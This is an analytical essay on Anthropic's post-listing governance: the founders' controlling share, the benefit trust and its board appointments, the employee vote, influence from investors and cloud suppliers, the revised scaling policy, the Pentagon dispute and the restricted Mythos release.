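The first members of the Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Its existence became public in late September, when Reuters obtained a copy of the unpublished filing. In the filing, Anthropic called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters report.

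A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share. Four of the seven can therefore direct its 50.1% of the vote, even if the other three and every outside stockholder oppose them. Those four together own about 7% of the company. They can elect the three directors the trust doesn't choose and pass or defeat almost anything else that goes to a general vote.

One of these three seats, Yasmin Razavi's, used to belong to investors. The final prospectus reserves no seat for investors, and Zinner, who read it, found that the general vote fills all three. Razavi was still a director in late October, but investors had lost the power to fill her seat and couldn't keep her there if the founders wanted someone else.

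If the founders can't form a majority, the Class F share follows the Class A vote. When 60% of Class A votes favour a proposal, 60% of the founders' special votes do too, so the result is the same as if the Class F share didn't exist. Such a split would leave the decision to the other stockholders, who may together hold more than four fifths of the Class A votes. This is unlikely with seven founders, because a yes-or-no vote among seven people produces a majority unless somebody abstains. It becomes more likely if one founder leaves, because the other six could divide evenly.

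The Class F share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, so five of the seven would have to leave first. With three left, two would be a majority and could control Anthropic's general vote. If one of the three then left, the remaining two would lose the special votes after 90 days.

At that point the ordinary Class A stockholders would gain real power for the first time. They would elect three directors, though the staggered board would slow them down, and the trust would keep its four seats.

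### The employee vote

The trust can freely choose only three of its four directors. Zinner notes that the prospectus adds an approval requirement for the fourth, the "designated" director. When the trust picks this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of the employees, according to a TechCrunch report of 27 October summarised by the Chinese news site ifeng.

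This is a significant concession because the board has seven seats, of which the founders can fill three and the trust can freely fill three. The designated director therefore decides which side has a majority whenever the two groups disagree. This check was probably at least part of what Mowshowitz meant when he wrote that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Suppose the trustees believe that managers are rushing out a dangerous model. Three of the trust's directors want to delay it, but the designated director sides with the founders' three directors. The trustees decide to remove the designated director, who has done nothing improper but disagrees with them. The nominating committee refuses, so the employees vote. If they back the trustees, the trust can find a new director and win the next board vote. Otherwise, the director stays and the model is released, even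 though the trust elected a majority of the board.

The check is weaker when the trust wants to fill an empty seat. TechCrunch described a power to reject the trust's candidate, but not to install someone else. The trust could presumably propose another candidate, but each rejection would leave the board with six members. If the chief executive still has a tie-breaking vote, a long vacancy would benefit the founders.

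The nominating committee has to act before employees get a vote. Daniela Amodei sits on it but can't refuse approval if the other members disagree. A board normally appoints its own committees, so four trust-elected directors working together could probably fill the committee with people who would approve the trust's decisions, but three couldn't. The committee is therefore the greatest threat to the trust when one of the trust's board seats is vacant or the designated director has already sided against it, which is also when the trust most needs to make a change.

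Employees' votes would be hard to predict. A long delay could cost them money, but they are also the people most likely to know whether a model is dangerous. The vote might work best as a protection against misinformed trustees, because the trustees would have to persuade people who build the models.

The founders can't vote Class E stock themselves, but they run the company that hires and promotes the people who can. Rijo reports that anyone who leaves for a competitor loses the stock. This rule stops a rival's staff from influencing Anthropic's board, but it also means that a researcher who resigns in protest and joins another AI company has no vote in the dispute that led them to resign.

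Anthropic probably chose this design because outside trustees who choose their own successors could make a bad decision, and it lets somebody who isn't an investor object. Popular AI describes the employees' role more broadly, as a vote on specified protections. For the trust, that role is a new limit. loops described no such check in the charter in force in early October, when the trust could elect all four of its directors without asking the staff.

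### Dissolving the trust after the listing

Removing the trust now requires the agreement of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of the stockholders, according to NPR. This rule replaced the old 85% threshold. If Anthropic had kept that threshold, the founders' 50.1% of the vote would have let them block the trust's removal. To remove it themselves, they would also have needed about 70% of the Class A votes (34.9 of the 49.9 percentage points held by Class A stock).

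Under the present rule, any founder can save the trust alone, which no founder could do before the listing. But if all seven founders agree to end it, they need fewer outside votes than under the 85% rule, and possibly none.

This depends on whether the majority vote includes the Class F share. If it does, the founders control 50.1% of the vote, and the seven of them can dissolve the trust without anyone else's support if they all agree. If only Class A votes count, the founders' own shares give them at least 17%, and they also need the votes of about two fifths of the Class A shares that other people own. NPR's summary is compatible with both readings. Mowshowitz's remark that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees" suggests that they can't do it alone, but he may have meant only the designated director.

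The founders would also have something to gain, because their Class F share helps elect every director that the trust doesn't choose. If the Class T stock disappeared and nobody replaced it, they would presumably control the election of the whole board. This gives them a conflict of interest in judging whether the trust is still needed. But any one founder who believes in the trust can protect it by refusing, and all seven helped create it.

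The effect of a unanimity rule over time also depends on whose consent it requires. If it requires the consent of all seven founders by name, the trust could not be dissolved this way after one of them died. If it requires only the founders who remain in the LLC, dissolving the trust gets easier as people leave, because fewer of them have to agree. The first version would suit people who want the trust to be permanent. The second would leave more room to correct a mistake, but would leave the decision to fewer people over time.

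Anthropic has also allowed for the Class T stock to cease to exist or pass to another holder. It said it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", as Reuters reported in the article carried by KSL. Even if the new holder had no commitment to Anthropic's mission, directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. This is a weak safeguard on its own, because the duty is so easy to meet that a new holder could choose directors who cared mainly about profit.

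### Who gained and who lost power

The changes are easiest to see seat by seat.

| Board seats | Who elected them before the listing | Who elects them now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two held by the Amodeis | Common stockholders | General vote, which the founders control |
| One held by Razavi | Voting preferred stockholders | General vote, which the founders control |
| Three of the trust's four | The trust | The trust |
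| The trust's designated seat | The trust | The trust, subject to the committee and an employee vote |

The founders gained the most. They probably already had a veto over removing the trust, but they could have lost it as new shares reduced their percentage. Now they have a majority of the general vote, which new shares can't reduce, and they can fill all three stockholder seats.

Outside investors with voting stock lost the most. They gave up a director of their own and the separate vote that preferred investors had on changes to the trust. Their ordinary votes also count for half as much as before, because all Class A stock together now has only 49.9% of the general vote. The Series G investors had at most about 11% of the votes in February and now have at most about 5.5% of the general vote, or less counting the new shares sold since.

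Amazon and Google had no general voting rights, so they lost none. Employees gained a small role that could prove decisive, because they may one day decide who holds the seventh vote on the board.

Outside investors can no longer remove the trust unless every founder agrees, which should make the trustees less afraid of displeasing those investors. But a single group now controls the other three board seats, whereas the trust used to face two groups that might have disagreed. The trust needs all four of its directors to outvote that group, and it had three when Anthropic filed its prospectus.

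## Whether investors gain influence without votes

Outside investors in Anthropic can't choose most of the directors, but they may still have influence, much as a bank influences the companies it lends to without having a vote. Some of these investors control money or computing power that Anthropic wants more of. How much influence this gives them depends on what they can withhold, which differs greatly among sovereign funds, venture firms and chip suppliers.

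### Sovereign funds and the Gulf memo

In July 2025 Dario Amodei told staff in a message that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would "enrich dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. Amodei had previously argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. Anthropic had also turned down Saudi money, according to The American Bazaar.

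Amodei reasoned that Anthropic needed the capital to stay competitive. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on, and that he wasn't thrilled about the downside. WIRED, which obtained the message, reported that he wanted purely financial investment and still opposed building large AI data centres in the Gulf. He also worried that Anthropic's hope of raising money in later rounds could give Gulf investors some soft power, and proposed to refuse if they asked for more than shares.

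The worry about later rounds is the most useful part of the memo for judging investors' influence. Once a fund has paid, it has little left to threaten the company with, but a potential lead investor could disappoint managers by staying out of the next round.

Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, called the plan an "ethical reversal", but a potentially unavoidable one. The best defence of the plan is Amodei's distinction between giving a government a share of the profits and giving it control of the technology. The trust supports this distinction, because no Gulf fund can buy the right to elect most of the board. But the argument that Anthropic must take money from authoritarian governments because its rivals do has no obvious limit. Anthropic could also use it to justify accepting further conditions from those governments.

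Seven months after the memo, MGX of Abu Dhabi co-led the Series G, and Qatar's fund also invested. Nobody has shown that either asked for anything besides shares. If they wanted something else, it would most obviously concern US policy on AI chip exports, but that is a guess based on the two governments' interests.

GIC, which manages Singapore's reserves, called its repeated investment in Anthropic an example of its "lifecycle investment approach". Such an investor is well placed to gain the soft power Amodei described, because managers can reasonably hope that it will invest again. GIC publicly praised Anthropic's growth, management and focus on safety, but this praise doesn't show whether it has also made requests in private.

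Anthropic's need for the Gulf money looks weaker in hindsight. By Mowshowitz's count of its cash, the company could have skipped the entire Series G and still had about $100 billion in October 2026. But Amodei couldn't have known that in July 2025, and a large bank balance may have helped persuade suppliers to sign long contracts.

### Hedge funds and venture firms

Financial investors in private companies usually negotiate a right to regular financial information and a chance to buy into later rounds. Anthropic has an investors' rights agreement of this general kind, which Rijo lists among the prospectus exhibits. The preferred stockholders also had their own director, Yasmin Razavi, until the listing ended their right to choose one. A director can argue with the chief executive before a decision and sees much more than an investor who gets quarterly accounts, but Razavi had only one of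 seven votes.

Venture funds also want to turn their shares into cash, because they typically promise to return money to their own backers within about ten years, so they have a reason to press a private company to list or sell itself. Anthropic's listing relieved that pressure, but few of the early holders have cashed out. Existing stockholders sold about $2 billion of stock in the roughly $81 billion offering, according to Zinner. The others still care about the price they will get later, and a public investor who dislikes a decision can now respond by selling.

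The best evidence of how financial investors behave comes from Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, which reached a crisis within weeks of the Series G. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which could force defence contractors to stop using its products.

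Two venture firms, Lightspeed and Iconiq, contacted Anthropic's executives and discussed possible solutions with other investors, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). Other investors approached people they knew in the Trump administration. Some investors were frustrated that Amodei had antagonised officials, and one person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem".

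Investors disagreed about Anthropic's standoff with the Pentagon. Mathews (2026) spoke to six of them for *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with Anthropic's position, while Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it cost the company money. Six investors can't represent roughly 270 holders, and Mathews expected the largest holders to have the most influence. Many of the largest stayed quiet in public. One investor told Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, that Anthropic had asked it to say nothing, so silence is poor evidence that investors disapproved.

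Investors could clearly get the chief executive's attention without using a vote, but there is much less evidence that they changed his mind. In early March, Anthropic was still refusing to drop its two restrictions, and some investors told Reuters that Amodei couldn't be seen to give in without alienating employees and customers. The investors mostly wanted a settlement and a friendlier tone. The episode would have tested their influence more if they had all demanded that Anthropic accept the military's terms or lose its next funding round.

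### Suppliers that own shares

Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic but have no general vote. They also rent it much of the computing power it needs to train and run Claude. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, used the minimum payments to them and to Microsoft in the amended prospectus of 2 November to calculate yearly averages over the contracts. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared the yearly amounts with each supplier's revenue.

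| Supplier | Minimum payments | Contract runs to | Average per year | Share of supplier's revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | $121.3 billion | July 2033 | $16.5 billion | 4.1% |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | April 2036 | $11.0 billion | 1.5% |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Mid-2033 | $6.7 billion | 2.1% |

Anthropic owes these minimums whether or not it uses the capacity. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic can end the contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach, though it can also cancel parts of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft hasn't delivered.

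The last column of the table suggests that the three suppliers need Anthropic's payments less than Anthropic needs their machines. If the trust's directors wanted to delay a model and Amazon disagreed, Amazon couldn't vote against them, and it would presumably still have to deliver the capacity it has promised. But Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more computing power than it has ordered, and Amazon can decide who gets its next data centre, how hard to promote Claude to its cloud customers, and whether to invest again. Amazon may not have to threaten anything, because managers who want its help later have a reason to avoid a dispute now.

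No public record shows Amazon, Google or Microsoft using a contract in this way. Zinner likewise writes that the existence of the suppliers' contractual rights doesn't show that anyone has used them to pressure the company.

Google and Amazon have attached conditions to some of their money. Google bought about $10 billion of shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and offered up to $20 billion more. The additional money depends partly on Anthropic meeting targets for its revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can defer payments tied to those targets. Google then bought another $10 billion of shares at the listing, which used up half of the offer. Of the $30 billion that Rijo described before the listing, $10 billion is therefore still conditional.

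A long delay for safety reasons could in principle cause Anthropic to miss Google's revenue targets. Anthropic says it has exceeded them in the past, but outsiders can't tell by how much because the company blacked out the figures in the published contract.

Amazon offered up to $15 billion more in $5 billion steps, each dependent on milestones for computing capacity. The chipmaker AMD tied a promise of up to $5 billion to the delivery and use of its chips. These terms reward Anthropic for growing and for buying the investors' products. None of the published conditions concerns the trust or the company's safety policies, though parts of the contracts remain secret.

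Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, will lend it up to $42 billion that Anthropic can use only to pay rent to Broadcom. The interest is 9% a year, and Broadcom adds it to the debt instead of collecting it in cash. The rate rises to 13% for notes issued during a "Breach Period", as the agreement calls it. On a $10 billion note, the difference would be about $430 million in the first year. Broadcom also owns some non-voting stock, but the scale of its loans and leases would give Anthropic reason to consider Broadcom's interests even without that stock.

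Nvidia also bought non-voting stock at the listing, and its chips power much of the computing capacity that Anthropic rents from other companies. Less is publicly known about its terms with Anthropic than about Amazon's or Google's.

The agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%. Each investor can waive its own cap, so the caps probably serve the investors rather than protect Anthropic, for instance by keeping their stakes below levels that would bring regulatory or accounting trouble. Amazon's 14.6% stake at the listing is already above its cap, perhaps because the cap counts shares that Anthropic hasn't issued yet.

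Investors' lack of votes also reduces disclosure. A prospectus must have a dedicated section on the company's dealings with major stockholders, but the rules define a major stockholder by voting stock. As Cape Fear Advisors pointed out, Anthropic's largest business relationships therefore fall outside the sections meant to reveal such ties. Readers have to find the terms elsewhere in the filing and in long contracts with key numbers missing.

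### What Amazon has done

Amazon has more money at stake in Anthropic's share price than in Anthropic's cloud payments to it. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on Anthropic, including $12.3 billion from marking up its holdings after the Series G (Fortune, 2026). By the end of September it valued its position at $238.7 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A 10% fall in that value would cost Amazon about $24 billion on paper, more than two years of Anthropic's minimum payments. One might therefore expect Amazon to defend the company.

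When Anthropic came up at a meeting in early 2026 between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Jassy declined to take its side, according to two people who spoke to Albergotti. Jassy also discussed the matter with Amodei. A trade group whose members include Amazon and Nvidia then wrote to Hegseth to object to the threatened designation, without naming Anthropic.

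In June Jassy and other technology leaders told senior officials that Anthropic's most advanced models posed security risks, according to one person cited in the Reuters report *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (Sultan, Nellis and Bensinger, 2026). Officials then ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut off both models worldwide. GeekWire cited an Axios report that at least five companies, including Amazon, had raised concerns just before the order. Anthropic said the flaws identified using Fable were "relatively simple" and that other public models could find them too.

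This episode shows that a non-voting owner can influence what happens to the company by talking to the government, and that neither the trust nor the founders' special votes protect against this. But nobody has shown that Amazon asked for the order, and officials might have acted without Amazon, since several other companies were complaining too. Amazon may also have been worried only about security, which would be a reason to welcome its intervention.

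### What competition authorities found

Competition authorities have looked at the suppliers' influence more closely than anyone else outside the companies. In British merger law, "material influence" is the lowest level of control that can bring a deal under review. An investor can have it without votes, for example if the company depends on the investor for loans or computing power. Officials may also consider whether the company avoids certain strategies to prevent conflict with the investor.

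The Competition and Markets Authority's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) reports that Amazon had obtained a right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues, and to raise concerns with them. The authority accepted that such rights could contribute to material influence. It did not decide whether Amazon had such influence, because Anthropic's British business was too small for the authority to have jurisdiction. The decision therefore does not establish that Amazon lacked influence.

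Google had similar consultation rights under a private side letter, first signed in October 2022. The Competition and Markets Authority learned of these rights only in April 2024, through the Amazon inquiry. It examined Google's position as a shareholder, supplier and source of funding, and read many of the companies' internal documents. In *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), it found that the evidence did not indicate that Google could exercise material influence. Other investors had the same or similar rights, which made Google's less special. Anthropic also told the authority that, to its knowledge, no trustee worked or had ever worked at Google.

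This finding is the best evidence that a large supplier can own much of Anthropic without steering it, because it rests on confidential documents as well as published terms. But it is two years old, and Google has since agreed to supply computing power worth at least $121.3 billion and bought another $20 billion of stock. The finding does not cover any influence those deals may bring.

American court papers from 2025 contain evidence both for and against investor influence. Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no votes, board seat or right to send an observer to board meetings, Data Center Dynamics reported. The US Justice Department considered forcing Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, but dropped the proposal. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's co-founders, had said the company would "suffer grievous harm" if Google had to cut its ties with AI start-ups, according to Thurrott's *Google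 Quietly Acquired 14 Percent of Anthropic*. Brown had reason to stress the harm because Anthropic wanted to keep Google's money, but his claim is still striking given that Google had no formal power.

### Spending and staff

Investors can also have influence indirectly, without asking for anything. Anthropic has signed for $895.4 billion of computing power and infrastructure, according to Sean, and it needs much more revenue to pay for it. These commitments will put pressure on a board that wants to slow down, even if no supplier says anything.

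Buying capacity in advance has worked well so far. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing power and infrastructure. A year later, these costs were 55% of revenue because sales had grown faster than the capacity the company had already ordered. If sales fall behind capacity, the costs take up a larger share of revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose about 47% from the previous quarter to $16.96 billion, but computing costs rose about 77% and reached 58% of revenue.

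If Anthropic delayed a new model by six months, it would owe the three cloud companies about $17 billion during the delay, assuming the minimums fall evenly over the contracts. Revenue from older models would cover at least part of that bill. But Anthropic has ordered capacity for the customers it expects to have, and it would still have to pay for the machines if a rival won those customers. Directors could decide that the delay was worth it, but they would know the cost when they made the decision.

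Staff have a similar interest because much of their wealth is in the company's shares. In early 2026 Anthropic was already arranging for employees to sell some of their shares to investors. Stock worth $1 million at the price investors paid in May and June was worth about $1.4 million at the offer price in November. Public trading makes any loss from a safety decision visible the same day, and a falling share price makes it harder to keep researchers rivals want to hire.

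It is only an inference that this makes staff less cautious. Some investors thought Amodei would alienate employees if he gave in to the Pentagon, which implies that staff were pressing him to accept a commercial risk. That is some evidence that employees with valuable shares will still defend a principle. But this principle concerned weapons and surveillance, and many customers liked Anthropic for defending it. Employees would have to sacrifice more to support a delay that sent customers to a competitor.

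### How much any one backer matters

Anthropic has enough money that no single investor could soon leave it short by withholding funds. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales in November. Together, these sums are about three and a half times the $70.7 billion of commitments that fall due in the following year. The $25 billion that Google and Amazon may still provide, subject to their conditions, is about a tenth of the combined sum. If Google deferred its part because of a safety delay, Anthropic could continue without much trouble.

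Investors have also competed for the shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an initial expected price of $70 to $78 per share for the public offering, and the company eventually charged $83. When investors compete, a company can refuse one investor's conditions and sell to another. Anthropic was less able to do this in 2025, when Amodei wrote the Gulf memo and Brown warned of grievous harm.

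Computing power is harder to replace than money because new data centres take a long time to build. Anthropic has spread its purchases across several suppliers here too. Claude runs on all three of the largest cloud platforms, and in the spring the company signed deals for capacity from Amazon, Google, Broadcom and SpaceX within a few weeks, according to GIC. Amazon was still its primary cloud provider and training partner.

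SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX, may be the supplier best able to hurt Anthropic quickly. Once all the capacity is running, Anthropic expects to pay it about $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter, which is nearly as much as Anthropic's entire computing bill for the third quarter of 2026. From early 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceX would also lose a great deal, since Cape Fear Advisors put the deal's yearly value at 63% of SpaceX's revenue. SpaceX's power comes from the contract and doesn't depend on owning Anthropic shares.

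Having many backers protects Anthropic best against a demand that only one of them makes. If Amazon wanted the company to favour its chips, or a Gulf fund wanted help with export rules, managers could refuse and rely on the others. Having many backers offers much less protection when they all want the same thing. Cloud companies, chipmakers, venture funds and employees with shares all gain when Anthropic grows quickly, so directors who wanted to slow down would struggle to find a backer who agreed.

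## What the trust and the board have done

Nine people served as trustees between 2023 and October 2026, and the trust put four directors on Anthropic's board. These appointments are the best evidence of how the trust behaves, because until the listing the trustees could make them at any time without anyone's permission. The dramatic decisions by which people more often judge Anthropic, such as its refusal of the Pentagon's terms, are weaker evidence about the trust, because the founders may well have made the same choices without it.

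### The trustees

| Trustee | Main post when appointed | Joined | Left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jason Matheny | RAND | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Evidence Action | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Effective Ventures US | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | Serving in October 2026 |
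| Richard Fontaine | Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | Serving in October 2026 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Brookings Institution | July 2026 | Serving in October 2026 |
| Chris Stubbs | Harvard University | October 2026 | Serving in October 2026 |

The trust has five seats but hasn't filled them all since Matheny left in December 2023. It had three members for about fourteen months after Christiano left, and was down to three again in January 2026, when Cuéllar joined and Bahl and Robinson finished their terms. Bernanke joined as the fourth member in July, Cuéllar left in August, and Stubbs filled one of the two open seats in October, as Kahn reported.

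The trust can function with three trustees, but any two of them then form a majority. Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar were the only trustees from late January to July 2026. In those months Anthropic closed the Series G, rewrote its main safety policy, had a dispute with the Pentagon and held back its most capable model. The same three trustees also chose two of the four directors.

The trustees knew a good deal about government. Fontaine had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department, and spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon, according to Anthropic. Cuéllar had been a justice of California's Supreme Court and had helped lead the state's working group on advanced AI models. So when the dispute with the Defense Department began, the trustees were well qualified to advise on it, probably more so than to judge a technical argument about whether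 a model was safe.

Cuéllar left the trust to join Anthropic, and in August he became its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and government relations. He had taken over a research centre at Stanford only the month before, according to Social Science Space's *Cuéllar Leaving Newly Begun Post at CASBS for Global Policy Role* (2026). Reuters reported that he answers to Daniela Amodei and that part of his job is to find common ground with the Trump administration.

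Cuéllar seems unlikely to have joined the trust in the hope of a job at Anthropic. When the company announced his appointment in January, he already planned to move to Stanford in July, and he did. But his later move to the company shows a gap in the rule that trustees have no financial stake. Trustees hold no equity and are paid only for their time and service, as Anthropic put it when Bernanke joined. A senior job at the company would pay far more, probably partly in stock, so a trustee who would like one has a reason to stay on good terms with the managers. A waiting period of a year or two would reduce the problem. Cuéllar went more or less straight from one role to the other, so either the trust has no such rule or somebody waived it.

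None of the departures looks like a protest. Matheny and Christiano left because of outside roles, and Bahl and Robinson praised Anthropic's leaders when they left. Robinson admired how well the commitment to safety had lasted as the company grew. However, their praise appeared in Anthropic's own announcement, which would be unlikely to include complaints.

### The directors and the empty seats

| Seat | Trust could fill it from | Director | Joined | Time empty or unused |
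| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 2023 | Jay Kreps | May 2024 | Up to a year |
| Second | July 2024 | Reed Hastings | May 2025 | About 10 months |
| Third | November 2024 | Chris Liddell | February 2026 | About 15 months |
| Fourth | February 2026 | Vas Narasimhan | April 2026 | About 2 months |
| Kreps's old seat | May 2026 | None by late October | n/a | At least 5 months |

From July 2024 to October 2026, the trust's board seats were empty for about a third of the time it had the right to fill them. The trust could have elected a majority of the board from November 2024, but its directors made up a majority for less than seven weeks, in April and May 2026. In October 2026, Kahn still said the trust would have a majority "eventually".

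This is a poor record for a body whose main job is to choose directors. The trustees may have had good reasons for going slowly. They work part-time, there were only three of them for much of the period, and few people are both qualified to sit on Anthropic's board and free of conflicts of interest. loops presumed that Kreps himself left because of a conflict. Anthropic's board had taken a year to find the first trustees, so a ten-month search for a director isn't unusual for the company.

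The fifteen-month wait for the third seat is harder to explain this way, because that seat would have given the trust its majority. Perhaps the trustees saw no need for a majority while they agreed with the founders. That would be reasonable if they could be sure of spotting trouble early enough to find a good director, but judging by their own searches, finding one takes most of a year.

The trust moved faster in 2026, when it added two directors in about two months. Anthropic was then a few months from filing to go public, and a company preparing to list needs experienced outside directors anyway. According to Anthropic, Liddell had been finance chief of three large companies and deputy chief of staff in the first Trump White House, and Narasimhan had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. Both are strong appointments by ordinary standards, as was Hastings, but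 investors choosing a board for a company like Anthropic might have picked the same people. Nothing in the CVs of the trust's directors indicates that they would behave differently from directors elected by investors.

### Dropping the promise to pause alone

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from 2023, committed the company to stop training or releasing more capable models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, regardless of what anyone else did. In February 2026, less than two weeks after announcing the Series G, Anthropic published a rewritten policy that separated the measures it would take by itself from those it thought the whole industry should adopt. The new policy no longer firmly committed Anthropic to pausing alone.

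Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer does little good if less careful rivals carry on, since they would then set the pace. It kept to this position in its prospectus, although Mowshowitz noted that it will accept outside evaluators inside the company even if its rivals don't. In June the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm, recommended that the world keep "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", in a passage quoted by *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The same publication reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. So Anthropic thinks a pause may become necessary but no longer promises to begin one by itself.

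Dropping the promise earned Anthropic nothing immediately, but it removed a potentially enormous cost. An indefinite pause would have let competitors overtake the company while it kept paying for computing power it had already ordered. There is no evidence that any Series G investor asked for the change, and preparing such a rewrite surely takes longer than twelve days, but the change was certainly in the investors' interest.

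Under the earlier policy, the board had to approve changes after consulting the trust, which gave the trust a formal but only advisory role. The trust had elected three of the six directors at the time, but if all three had voted against the rewrite, Dario Amodei could presumably have passed it with his tie-breaking vote. We don't know whether they wanted to vote against it. If the trustees objected, they failed to stop the rewrite, and if they agreed, they accepted that Anthropic should give up its strongest promise because of competition.

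Sceptics can reasonably treat this change as their best evidence. In 2023, Anthropic's main example of why it needed a trust was the temptation to release a powerful model before competitors do. Less than three years later, the company relaxed its policy, explicitly citing competitors, and the trust didn't prevent it.

The promise to pause was valuable because it would still bind people who had changed their minds under pressure, and nobody can now rely on the RSP for that. The founders and trustees may nevertheless have changed their minds for good reasons. A supporter could argue that the trust exists to protect the public and needn't defend every policy the company once wrote. A trustee might sincerely conclude that an unrealistic promise is worse than a modest one the company will keep.

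### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

The Defense Department, which had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, without the company's exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In late February 2026, two days after the new RSP came out, Amodei publicly refused to drop the exceptions. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department carried out its threat to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

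The refusal was narrower than some coverage suggested. Parallax, an anonymous blog, points out that Anthropic declined only to remove these two restrictions and never declined to work with the military in general.

Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, since $200 million is about one day's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The designation was much more dangerous because it also threatened Anthropic's sales to defence contractors. In June *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argued that Anthropic had paid "a real and continuing price" for its position, and that seems right. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation and closed the case, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. By then Anthropic had spent about six months under threat without knowing whether it would win.

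The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept a serious commercial risk for a principle, but we learn much less from it about the trust. Amodei announced the decision and took the criticism for it, and nobody has documented any part the trustees played. Fontaine and Cuéllar may have given valuable advice in private, but a chief executive with no trustees could have made the same decision.

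Parallax adds that the pressure came from a government, whereas Anthropic designed the trust to resist stockholders. This is mostly right, although some investors did complain about how Amodei was treating officials. If those investors had elected most of the board, directors might have told Amodei to settle. The trust may therefore have helped just by filling board seats that investors would otherwise have filled. I think this is the best argument that the trust mattered in the dispute, but it is about keeping investors out, and would hold equally well if the trustees always did what the founders wanted.

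### Restricting Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Criminals could have used it to break into systems that nobody had yet repaired. Anthropic gave access only to a limited group of technology companies and maintainers of important software, so that they could find and fix flaws first, and offered up to $100 million in free use for this work.

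The restriction cost Anthropic whatever it would have earned by selling its best model to everyone immediately. Outsiders can't say how much that was. The most capable models are expensive to run, and Anthropic was short of computing power, so it might have had to ration Mythos anyway. The restricted release brought the company a lot of attention and let it work closely with large customers on a problem they cared about.

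Investors seem to have thought that neither this restriction nor the Pentagon dispute did much damage. By May, the company's valuation was about two and a half times its February level. It might have risen further without the restriction and the dispute, but a company growing that fast hasn't yet faced the kind of sacrifice the trust was designed for.

Trustees reportedly encouraged the restricted release of Mythos. It is the only one of the three decisions in which they are known to have taken a side, and they favored caution. But "encouraged" could mean anything from changing a reluctant chief executive's mind to agreeing with a plan that managers had already made. Nobody has reported that Anthropic's managers wanted a general release and gave way. The directors chosen by the trust also didn't have a board majority yet, since Narasimhan joined a week after the announcement.

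Trust-elected directors also lacked a majority during the other two decisions. They held three of six seats both when the board dealt with the RSP and the Pentagon and when Anthropic restricted Mythos. So none of the three decisions shows how a board with a trust-elected majority would act.

### What the trustees have to see and approve

The trust's main formal role in safety decisions comes from the current RSP. Under this policy, Anthropic writes Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and set out its plans for developing or releasing them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated manager, make the final decision on whether the assessment and plans are adequate (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*), and they don't normally need the trust's agreement.

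As an exception, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that a rival's model already poses a similar risk. For example, managers might argue that releasing a model that could give some help to people planning cyberattacks is acceptable because attackers can already get similar help elsewhere.

This gives the trustees a real power beyond electing directors. They generally have to work through the board, but here they can withhold approval themselves. The power also applies in the right place, because a company under commercial pressure is most likely to be convinced by the argument that "our competitors are doing it anyway". A similar argument led Anthropic to give up its promise to pause alone.

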